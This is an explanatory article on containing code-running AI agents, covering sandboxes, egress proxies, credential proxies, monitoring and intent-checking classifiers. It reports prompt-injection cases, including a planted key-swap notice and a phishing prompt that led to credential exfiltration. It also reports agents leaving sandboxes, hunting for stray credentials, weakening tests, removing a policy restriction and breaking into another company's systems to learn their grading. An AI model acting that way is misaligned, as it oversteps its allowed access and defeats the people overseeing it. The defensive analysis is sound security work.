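# Runtime containment and intent verification for AI agents that run code

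## Agents that run code and two ways to control them

A code-executing agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes commands or programs, has surrounding software run them, and reads the results. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests, and repeats these steps until the model stops proposing actions and writes a reply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Engineers usually call that software the harness.

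Such an agent acts on real files and accounts, so its operator needs a way to keep it from doing damage. Runtime containment means limiting which files, networks, credentials and systems the agent's code can reach while it runs, whatever the code's purpose. Intent verification means inferring or testing the purpose behind the agent's actions and using that judgment to allow them, block them or refer them to a person. An operator can use both, as Claude Code's users often do. The two can fail for different reasons, since containment depends on enforcing the limits and intent verification depends on judging the purpose correctly.

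### From a request to its effect

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, which also stores credentials for the company's cloud account in a file where ordinary command-line tools can find them.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness assembles a prompt before calling the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which the agent's code runs), the current folder and, last, the developer's message. The model answers with text, which is either a final reply or a tool call that names a tool and its arguments, for instance "run the test suite in this folder". The tool call itself changes nothing on the laptop. The harness reads it and either carries it out or refuses it.

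If the harness runs the command, the operating system starts a process, normally with the developer's privileges. The process can open files, install packages, start further processes and send requests to other machines. If a request carries a valid credential, the outside system (here the cloud provider) will usually carry it out, because a request with the developer's key looks much the same whether the developer or the agent sent it. The harness then adds the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from the user can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

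Someone can step in at every stage, either by limiting what is possible or by judging what the agent proposes or has done.

| Stage | Ways to limit | Ways to judge |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Choose the folders, tools and credentials for the session | Screen the request for misuse |
| Model proposal | None that is firm: training changes only what the model tends to propose | Read the proposal, or the reasoning text before it |
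| Harness | Refuse calls outside a list of permissions | Ask the user or a second model to approve the call |
| Operating system | Confine the process in a sandbox | Record which process touched which file |
| Network | Allow only certain destinations and requests (egress control) | Inspect what the request carries |
| Outside system | Issue narrow or read-only credentials | Look for unusual activity on the account |

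A control covers only the actions that pass through it. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies to the harness's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails. A control must also be able to block actions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) points out that a hook that only observes tool calls is not enough, because the harness has to reject a call before it takes effect.

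The kind of evidence available also changes along the path. The harness has both the user's request and the model's proposal, so it is the natural place to check whether the proposal fits the request. The operating system and the network have a better record of what the code did, including actions that never appeared in the proposal, but very little evidence of why.

### Limiting reach, judging purpose, and the two meanings of "intent"

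Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and supervising "what it's able to do" by enforcing boundaries on its access. The boundaries are meant to cap the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. For example, a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether through a user, the model or an attacker. *Containment Verification* (2026) extends this idea by proposing mathematical proofs about the software between the model and the world. These proofs hold for every output the model could produce, so they need no assumption about the model's aims, but they do require every effect to pass through the software they cover.

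Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is a working example of intent verification. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool call, and blocks the call if the user has not authorized it. This is a task-consistency check, which judges whether a proposed action fits the assigned task.

"Intent" in that sentence means task intent, which is what the user or operator wants done. Model intent is what the model's own behaviour is directed at, which may be different. People on both sides of the debate use "intent" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

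Research on task intent treats it as an authorization problem. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which standing policy permits a tool call that the user's current request does not. For example, a developer's account may be allowed to delete cloud storage, but a developer who asks the agent to repair a test has not asked for that. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the intents of the organization, the agent's assigned role, the agent's developer and the current user. It treats the first three as the trusted specification and checks the user's request against them, so an employee cannot authorize what the employer forbids.

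A model's intent is harder to establish. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intent by the reasons for which an agent chooses its decision, and argue that this definition can be used to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. They acknowledge that ascribing intent to AI systems is contentious and that no theory of intent is universally accepted.

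An agent can pursue the user's goal by means the user never approved, for example by using a stray credential it comes across to finish the job. A model with a goal of its own might also, for a long while, take only actions that suit the task. A task-consistency check has a fair chance of catching the first agent but would have little evidence against the second. Anthropic's check does not try to infer the model's goal, and it removes the agent's own prose before the second model sees the record so that the agent cannot persuade that model to approve its actions.

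Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, objects to intent verification. He told VentureBeat (2026) that observing an agent's actions is a solvable problem and "Intent is not", because language always allows deception. CrowdStrike sells software that observes actions, so it has a commercial interest in this view. His argument has force against any method that relies on a model's account of itself, but much less against comparing a command with the user's request, where the difficulty is ambiguity in what the user said.

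### Why code is different from a fixed menu

Many software assistants choose from a fixed list of functions, such as looking up an order, sending a message or creating a calendar entry, so their designers can check what each function could do. A shell, the program through which users type commands to an operating system, has no such list. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces a harness's description of its shell tool, which gives the side effects as "anything the command does", including file creation, network calls, package installation and version-control operations.

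Operators could withhold the shell, but their agents would perform worse and use more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on office tasks with either a shell or a catalogue of typed functions. On a benchmark that simulates a software company, the shell-only agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher. On professional analysis in banking, consulting and law, the gain was smaller, at 4.8 to 7.4 points. The shell-only agents also used 19 to 72% fewer tokens. An intermediate design, in which the model writes programs that can call only the approved functions, generally did worse than the shell. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where an operator can isolate whatever code the agent runs, and the intermediate design where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

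A list of approved commands does not restrict an agent to a fixed set of actions either. An agent with permission to run Python can run any program written in Python, so auto mode sets aside users' standing approvals for general interpreters. The test runner in the running example has the same problem. Bouras and colleagues observe that pytest, a common Python test tool, imports the project's own modules, so an approved command can execute untrusted code from the repository. The agent may have written some of that code a minute earlier, but a check of the command's text would find only a request to run the tests.

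### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Or an outside attacker may reach the agent through its tools, files or network access. NIST leaves out the deliberate use of agents for cyberattacks and has a separate category for models in which someone has planted a backdoor. Both lists include harm from a model that no one has tampered with.

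Agents are vulnerable to an attack that ordinary software is not, called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is so hard to eliminate. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker types commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database can process commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so it processes an instruction in a web page like any other text. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks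 into misusing its privileges.

For a coding agent, the planted text can be in a project's documentation, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically, a source code comment or the output of a command. Training has made models much more resistant, though unevenly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models without extra safeguards, and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Attackers also succeed more often when they keep trying. On a different benchmark, Anthropic put the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for one attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model.

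### What could go wrong with the failing test

The first source of risk is the user. A careless developer might tell the agent to do whatever gets the test to pass, without mentioning that the test uses a live database, and the agent might then reset that database. A malicious employee might ask the agent to copy the cloud credentials to an outside address and claim this is for debugging. In the second case, the action matches the request exactly, so comparing it with the user's wishes would reveal no problem. Only a rule from someone other than the user, or a boundary around the credentials, would stop it. An attacker can evade the same check by sending the developer a prompt to paste.

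The model can cause trouble even when nobody involved is malicious. Suppose the test fails because a service rejects the agent's login. The agent might search the laptop for another credential, find the cloud key and use it. Anthropic describes a similar incident, in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The agent might also weaken the test until it passes. A sandbox that excludes the credential file keeps the agent from finding the key there, but it can't prevent the agent from weakening the test, because the agent has to edit project files to do its job.

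Bouras and colleagues describe a case close to this one for the outside attacker. Someone plants a file in the project that, when the tests run, prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should replace it in the source code. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can then forge logins. The edit changes an ordinary source file and needs neither the cloud credentials nor the network, so it falls within permitted access, the access that a boundary leaves open because the task needs it. Auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, would not send the edit to its second model either, because it allows edits inside the project folder on the ground that people can review them later. The remaining defenses are a scan of the test output for planted instructions and the developer's own review of the changes.

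### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic writes, it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Human review had also weakened. By August, Anthropic reported, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 security papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 3.5% dealt with code execution. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that summer's disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered real outside systems during testing. Supporters of containment and supporters of intent verification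 could both cite these incidents. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (2026), by Sancho, a threat researcher at the security vendor TrendAI, argues that the models simply pursued their assigned goals and that the lesson is to control what a model can reach. Anthropic, in an assessment of its own models' incidents, agreed that proper isolation would have prevented them, but it also found the models reckless and biased in their reasoning, and concluded that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

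## The case for containment and how it is built

Supporters of containment argue that an agent's bad plan, whether it comes from malice, error or manipulation, does no harm until a process opens a file, sends a request or changes a record. An operator can control those actions without knowing what led to them.

### Why limit reach first

Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike states this view bluntly. In an interview for TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense*, Zaitsev said that when an agent intends to contact an untrusted server, the question is "do you allow that to occur or not?", and that the intention itself is not the problem. On this view it makes no difference whether an attacker hijacked the agent or the model hallucinated. Zaitsev added that the necessary tools already exist. For more than fifteen years security companies, including CrowdStrike, have sold endpoint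 detection and response (EDR), software that records what each process on a machine does, traces it back to the process that started it, and can block an action that breaks a rule.

VentureBeat reported an incident, disclosed by CrowdStrike's chief executive, that illustrates what Zaitsev has in mind. An agent working for the head of a Fortune 50 company rewrote the company's security policy. Nobody had compromised the agent. It lacked a permission it needed to fix a problem, so it removed the restriction, and every identity check passed. A search for malice would have found none, but comparing the agent's actions with the executive's request might have caught the change. The company discovered the change by accident, so the case supports limiting what agents can access more than it supports observing them. Denying the agent write access to the policy would have prevented the change.

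Anthropic's engineers also secure the agent's environment first, mainly because a single boundary, such as keeping credentials out of the sandbox, works whatever the source of harm, while training and classifiers only make harm less likely. Anthropic tested this in an internal exercise in February 2026, when a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

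The number comes from one prompt that a researcher designed to succeed, so it doesn't measure how often phishing works in general. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the number. As with the malicious employee, the action matched the request, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A rule that blocks access to the credential file or blocks the outgoing request would still have worked.

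Agents' code reads files, opens network connections and starts processes like other software, so operators can contain it with tools that attackers were testing long before agents existed. More capable models may also need firmer limits. Anthropic finds that they make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It has seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a task. This is a reason to list what an agent may reach and block everything else, since a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps.

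Containment also has commercial appeal because it lets people stop watching the agent. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, says the boundary lets an agent work without asking at every step. Users do not have to rely on the agent's intentions alone, because they can trust that it is "operating inside enforced limits".

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a more guarded case for containment in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They expect further investment in control to achieve more than further investment in alignment, the effort to give models acceptable aims. By control they mean security for AI agents, including company practices as well as sandboxes. Their main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems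 to find out how they were being graded. They argue that known control methods would have prevented this, but that control is not a solved problem. More capable agents will need better methods, and existing methods still have to be made into usable tools that companies adopt.

Their comparison is about where to invest next, so it is compatible with thinking that alignment matters a great deal. They also concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. This weakens the case for containment in general, because containment protects people only if operators build it.

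### Four ways to isolate the code

Programs use the disk and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the real kernel the agent's code can still call.

The lightest mechanism restricts one process and everything it starts. macOS has a built-in feature for this called Seatbelt, and on Linux a small program called bubblewrap does the same job, often together with seccomp, a filter that makes the kernel block chosen system calls. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Anthropic explains that, by default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can read almost everything on the computer. The kernel applies these limits while the command runs, so they hold even if an approved command does more than its name suggests.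 This helps with test runners such as pytest, because any code they import runs under the same limits.

The sandbox also blocks writes to the harness's own settings files inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them could give later commands wider access.

The operator has to trust both the kernel, where a bug could let code escape, and the harness, which decides when to apply the sandbox. Claude Code leaves the sandbox off until the user turns it on. If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it unless the user has chosen otherwise. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can request to rerun it outside the sandbox, unless a stricter setting prevents this. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The harness applies permission rules to Claude's built-in file tools, and the helper programs it starts run with the user's full access.

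When an operating system has no suitable feature, engineers have to assemble one. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes three Windows tools that OpenAI considered and rejected. The native app sandbox suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but Codex runs shells, compilers and whatever else the job requires. A disposable virtual desktop would have separated Codex from the developer's real files and tools. Windows also has trust labels for files, but relabelling the project folder would have opened it to every low-trust process on the machine. OpenAI instead gave the sandbox its own identity. A write succeeds only if both the user and that identity have permission for the folder.

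A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system, the other running processes and the network. The operator chooses which folders from the host machine to mount inside it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a container that runs as an ordinary user, with no special privileges, read-only system files, no network, and limits on memory and the number of processes. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, and an operator can block more. Any call that isn't blocked goes to the host's kernel. Anthropic's guide rates the isolation of process sandboxes as "good" and of containers as "setup dependent", so a carelessly configured container can be the weaker of the two.

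gVisor, an open-source program, reduces the exposure by placing a substitute kernel between the code and the real one. A component called the Sentry answers the code's system calls itself. According to the developers' account in gVisor's *Security Model*, no call passes straight through to the host, and the Sentry can make only a short list of host calls of its own. When the Sentry needs something it has no right to fetch, it asks a companion process called the Gofer, which gVisor's developers describe as slightly more trusted. An attacker who knows of a bug in the Linux kernel would therefore have to take over the Sentry first, and would then have few host calls to work with. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project for running agents' code on clusters of machines, recommends gVisor on top of a hardened container.

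gVisor slows some code down. According to Anthropic, pure computation runs at almost full speed under gVisor and simple system calls take about twice as long, but work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A large test suite could well do this. gVisor also depends on the host for protection against hardware attacks and programs that use up memory.

A virtual machine gives the code a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, uses processor features to keep the virtual machine separate from the host. A bug in the virtual machine's kernel does not by itself expose the host's kernel. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, a hypervisor built for small virtual machines, boots one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The operator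 has to trust the hypervisor and the code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices for the virtual machine.

| Mechanism | What enforces the limit | What the operator must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel | The kernel, and the harness that applies the sandbox | Some tools fail inside it |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel and the container's configuration | More setup |
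| gVisor | The Sentry, backed by the host's kernel | The Sentry, the Gofer, the host calls they make and the hardware | Slow handling of many files |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | The hypervisor, its imitation devices and the hardware | A whole operating system to start and maintain |

The table is not a strict ranking. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls a virtual machine the strongest separation, but the company's deployment guide gives virtual machines and gVisor the same rating and warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer. gVisor's developers, who favour their own design, point out that the code that imitates hardware devices for a virtual machine can be more complicated than a system call, and that bugs in it are just as dangerous. How well the operator sets up a mechanism may matter more than which mechanism they choose.

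Operators can also combine mechanisms. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (writing as akingscote, 2026) thinks an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop, but that tests of hacking ability need a set of nested defenses. Products differ in which attacks they miss. *AI Insight #5*, a small comparison by TNG Technology Consulting, tested four sandboxes, two of them TNG's own, against six kinds of attack, and none blocked everything.

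An operator must also decide whether the harness runs inside or outside the boundary. If it runs inside, the boundary also confines its file tools and helper programs. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) keeps the harness outside and runs every command issued by the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi in a separate Linux sandbox with only the approved folders and hosts. Willison's three prototypes use different isolation technologies behind the same protocols, so an operator could switch to a stronger one without changing the agent.

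### Controlling what leaves the sandbox

File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out whatever it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can tamper with the system to regain network access.

To control egress, the operator first blocks all network access from the sandbox, then opens a single channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a private network with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every network connection except the one to the proxy. Anthropic's original design linked the sandbox to the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between processes on the same machine. The proxy compares the requested host with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Depending on the settings, a request for an unlisted domain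 goes to the user, goes to auto mode's second model, or fails. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also keeps network access off for local work unless the user enables it.

OpenAI's experience on Windows shows why the network has to be cut off first. Its early prototype left the network connected and pointed programs' proxy settings to a dead address. This stopped most developer tools, but a program could ignore the settings and connect directly. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and says many harmless programs would have bypassed it too. Codex now runs offline commands under a separate Windows user account, and the system firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. The firewall rule requires administrator rights during installation, which the team had hoped to avoid. On Linux, a program that ignores Claude Code's proxy cannot connect because it has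 no other route.

Anyone who relies on a proxy has to trust its code, the list of allowed domains and every service on that list. Claude Code's proxy normally reads only the host name that the program supplies. It does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot examine the contents of a request, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to disguise its destination. A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but it also handles every password and file in readable form. Custom proxies deserve particular suspicion because Anthropic found, across its products, that standard hypervisors and system-call filters held while its own proxy let data out. Anthropic now treats each allowed domain as permission to use every function available there. Formal proof could eventually reduce how much of this software operators have to take on trust.

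### Keeping credentials outside

An agent often needs to use an account but doesn't need to know its password or key. Usually, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the credential. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy adds it and forwards the request. Anthropic recommends this partly because the same proxy can restrict where requests go and log them. Alternatively, the agent can call a purpose-built tool, such as one that accepts version-control commands and passes them to a service on the host, which then logs in.

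Some programs won't start without a credential, so Claude Code can give them a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real value when a request goes to an approved host. According to Anthropic, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, and it has to re-sign requests to Amazon's cloud, because each must carry a signature computed from the secret key. Users should also name the hosts that may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy will supply it to every allowed host.

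Hosted services work on the same principle. For Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the developer's GitHub token in a separate proxy and issues narrower credentials for use inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions a firewall from the hosting company Vercel that adds credentials at the edge of the network.

These measures stop an agent from copying a key, but the agent can still use the account for as long as the proxy keeps adding the key to its requests. If the key permits deleting storage, the agent can delete it. The operator therefore has to set narrow permissions and trust the outside service to enforce them.

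### Recording what the code did

Operating-system monitoring works from events. According to VentureBeat, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor tracks commands, scripts, file activity and network connections, and traces which process started which. A cloud provider often cannot tell a developer's requests from an agent's, but this record can separate them by whether the developer's terminal or the agent's harness started the process.

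To stop an action, the sensor has to apply a rule before the action completes, so the operator must trust the sensor, the kernel that supplies its events and the people who wrote the rules. The rules are a weak point in Zaitsev's argument. Establishing which process changed a file may well be a solvable problem, but somebody still has to decide whether the change was wrong. VentureBeat noted that Falcon's process record could reveal a change like the rewritten security policy, but that CrowdStrike shipped no dedicated rule for it. Detecting unusual behaviour also requires a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour, which a company has to build before deployment.

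Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software could not monitor its activity. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, so the EDR software on the host could detect only a single hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. Monitoring software inside the virtual machine could observe more, but an agent with full rights there could interfere with it.

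akingscote would rather build the two together, with gVisor for isolation and monitoring based on eBPF, a feature that runs small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel. The hard part then becomes processing millions of early signals fast enough to act on them.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has used these mechanisms in three products, choosing among them largely based on how well the typical user could supervise the agent.

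| Design | What the agent's code can reach | What the user has to do | What would remain if the agent gained full rights inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container on Anthropic's servers (claude.ai) | A temporary file system, and none of the user's own files | Nothing | gVisor and the limits on the surrounding servers |
| Sandbox on the developer's machine (Claude Code) | The project folder for writing, most of the computer for reading, and approved domains | Judge shell commands when asked | Little on the machine itself; limits in outside systems |
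| Virtual machine on the user's computer (Claude Cowork) | The folders the user selects, and any connectors the user adds | Choose the folders | The hypervisor's boundary and the controls outside the guest |

The claude.ai chat service has the smallest reach. It runs code in a gVisor container whose files disappear when the session ends. Even an administrator inside gVisor can change only virtual resources, such as the container's own clock and settings. Since none of the user's files are in the container, the main job is to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers apart, which is conventional security work. But a developer can't use this design to repair a project on a laptop.

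Claude Code needs access to the user's laptop, and at first it relied on the user's judgment. It could read files freely but needed approval to write, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic considered this reasonable for developers, who can read shell commands and regularly install software from strangers. It added the process sandbox when users began approving requests without much attention. The sandbox shares the laptop's kernel, so an agent that gained full control of that kernel would control the laptop. Bypassing the sandbox is easier, because the harness runs outside it and determines which commands are sandboxed. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can get a command run without the sandbox.

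Most Cowork users are not programmers, so Anthropic thought it unfair to ask them to judge shell commands. It put the agent in a virtual machine (the guest) with its own kernel, mounted the folders the user selected, and left the credentials in the host's keychain. The agent gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's login. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent gained administrator access inside the guest. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic kept them minimal.

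In the first version of Cowork, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine. No program outside had the authority to grant an exception, so neither an attacker nor a tired user could obtain one. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness out and kept code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers (programs that connect the agent to other software) to the host, where they run like anything else the user installs. Anthropic judges that moving the harness weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to the agent's code. That seems right for the code, but the design again has trusted software outside the virtual machine, which the first version had avoided, and the virtual machine no longer restricts the tool servers.

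### Containing the agent that fixes the test

Suppose the developer with the failing test turns on Claude Code's sandbox with its default settings. The tests can write to the project folder but cannot contact unapproved hosts. They can still read the file with the cloud credentials, because the sandbox allows reading almost everywhere by default and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. If a command prints that file, the harness will add the contents to the prompt and send them to the model's provider. To prevent this, the developer has to block the file in the sandbox settings and add a separate permission rule for Claude's own file-reading tool, which the sandbox does not cover.

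A container makes it easier to keep files away from the agent. The developer mounts the project folder and nothing else from the home folder, so the agent's code cannot see the credential file. The project itself may still hold secrets, and Anthropic's list of what to check for includes environment files, package-registry tokens and private keys. Anthropic's sample configuration mounts the code read-only, which suits an agent that only analyses a project. This agent has to edit the code, so the developer could use an overlay, a file system that stores changes in a separate layer for a person to accept or discard.

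The container has no network connection except the channel to a proxy on the laptop. The proxy allows connections to the model's provider and, if the tests install packages, a package registry. If the failing test calls the company's cloud service, the developer can create a test account with read-only access and give its key to the proxy. The agent can then run the test without holding any key, and it cannot use the test account to delete storage.

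Databases are more troublesome because many database programs ignore proxy settings, so they cannot connect from inside Claude Code's process sandbox even to an approved host. On Linux, they also can't reach a database running elsewhere on the same laptop. The workaround in Anthropic's documentation is to exclude the relevant script from the sandbox and ask the user to approve each run. The script then has the developer's full access, and the agent may have edited it. This is especially risky for a test runner, whose purpose is to run code the agent has just changed. A throwaway database inside the container would avoid the need for this exception.

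Whether to use a virtual machine instead depends mostly on whose code the tests run. A stranger's project may contain code written to attack the kernel, which justifies the extra work of running a separate one. For the developer's own project, most of the benefit comes from limiting which folders, hosts and credentials the agent can use. In either case, the agent can still use its permitted access to weaken the test or swap in the attacker's signing key. An overlay lets the developer reject such an edit if they read it and recognise what it does.

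## The case for verifying intent and how it is done

Containment leaves an agent free to misuse whatever access its job requires. An agent that publishes a company's software needs a credential that can also take down the company's website. Narrower credentials reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the same command can be right in one task and wrong in another. Supporters of intent verification conclude that a person or a program has to judge what each action is for.

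### Why purpose matters

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, from a team at Microsoft, uses prompt injection to show why intent matters. A security agent may have good reason to analyse a file of planted instructions, but a travel-planning agent has none. Both might have permission to open the file, and its contents are the same either way, so a check has to take each agent's purpose into account.

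Purpose also matters once a boundary has failed, so Anthropic wants Claude to behave well even then. During a security exercise, one of Anthropic's research models broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised that the systems were real. Anthropic suspects this was luck, because the model carried on in most reruns.

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, made a similar point about the Hugging Face incident, telling a conference that the company "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense" (CRN, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, 2026). The agents were trying to pass a test, not do damage. This is hard to reconcile with his colleague Elia Zaitsev's view that the intention itself is not the problem, but Kurtz did not recommend verifying intent. He called the outcome luck, warned that attackers will put no such limits on their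 agents, and launched a product that gives defenders stronger AI. His remark is good evidence that intent affects how much harm a breach does, but it is no evidence that anyone can check intent in advance.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, works at METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and that, if their motivations stay the same, they will try their hardest to find holes. She wants common standards, enforced on every company, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat.

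A supporter of containment could answer that defenders get better models too. Anthropic already has unreleased models try to escape its sandboxes so that its engineers can fix the weaknesses they find. It is uncertain whether defenders can keep up this way, but Cotra's argument doesn't depend on them failing often, because an agent trying to escape needs only one gap.

Developers also need to know why an agent misbehaved in order to choose the right fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on "model forensics", points out that a bad action does not prove bad intent, because the model may have had benign reasons. A simple text filter may keep an accident from recurring, but a model that meant to subvert its instructions will get around the filter. METR has asked AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them, according to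 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests why the training matters. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the same model did nothing as serious. If cheating in one setting can lead to a general willingness to do harm for a high score, an operator who fixes only the flaw the agent exploited will probably see the same behaviour elsewhere.

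Neither company proposes to give up containment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists alignment as a separate part of its plan, alongside security and containment, monitoring, and incident response.

### How a task-consistency check works

A task-consistency check compares a proposed action with the user's request before the harness runs the action. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review are the best-documented examples.

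The harness first determines whether an action needs checking. In Anthropic's original design, tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere go to the checker, which Anthropic calls a classifier, unless a narrow rule already allows them. In Codex, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to leave the sandbox.

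Most actions never reach the reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

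Next, the harness assembles the evidence. Auto mode gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own prose and the outputs of earlier tools, where an attacker may have planted instructions. If a web page contains instructions to post a file of secrets to an outside address, the classifier can recognise that the user never asked for this without reading the page.

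With this protection in place, the classifier cannot always determine whether the agent looked up a name or made it up. For example, the agent might propose to cancel job "abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. When Anthropic included the missing text, the classifier did worse at catching overeager actions. When it removed the user's messages, the classifier blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

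OpenAI gives its reviewer more information: the user's messages, the relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks. It therefore has better evidence of where a name or address came from, but an attacker's text can reach it too. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

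Auto mode's classifier has to decide whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. It first compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, then looks for exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and then considers the user's intent. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it does not authorize a change. The classifier also has to judge a command by its effect rather than its text, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does.

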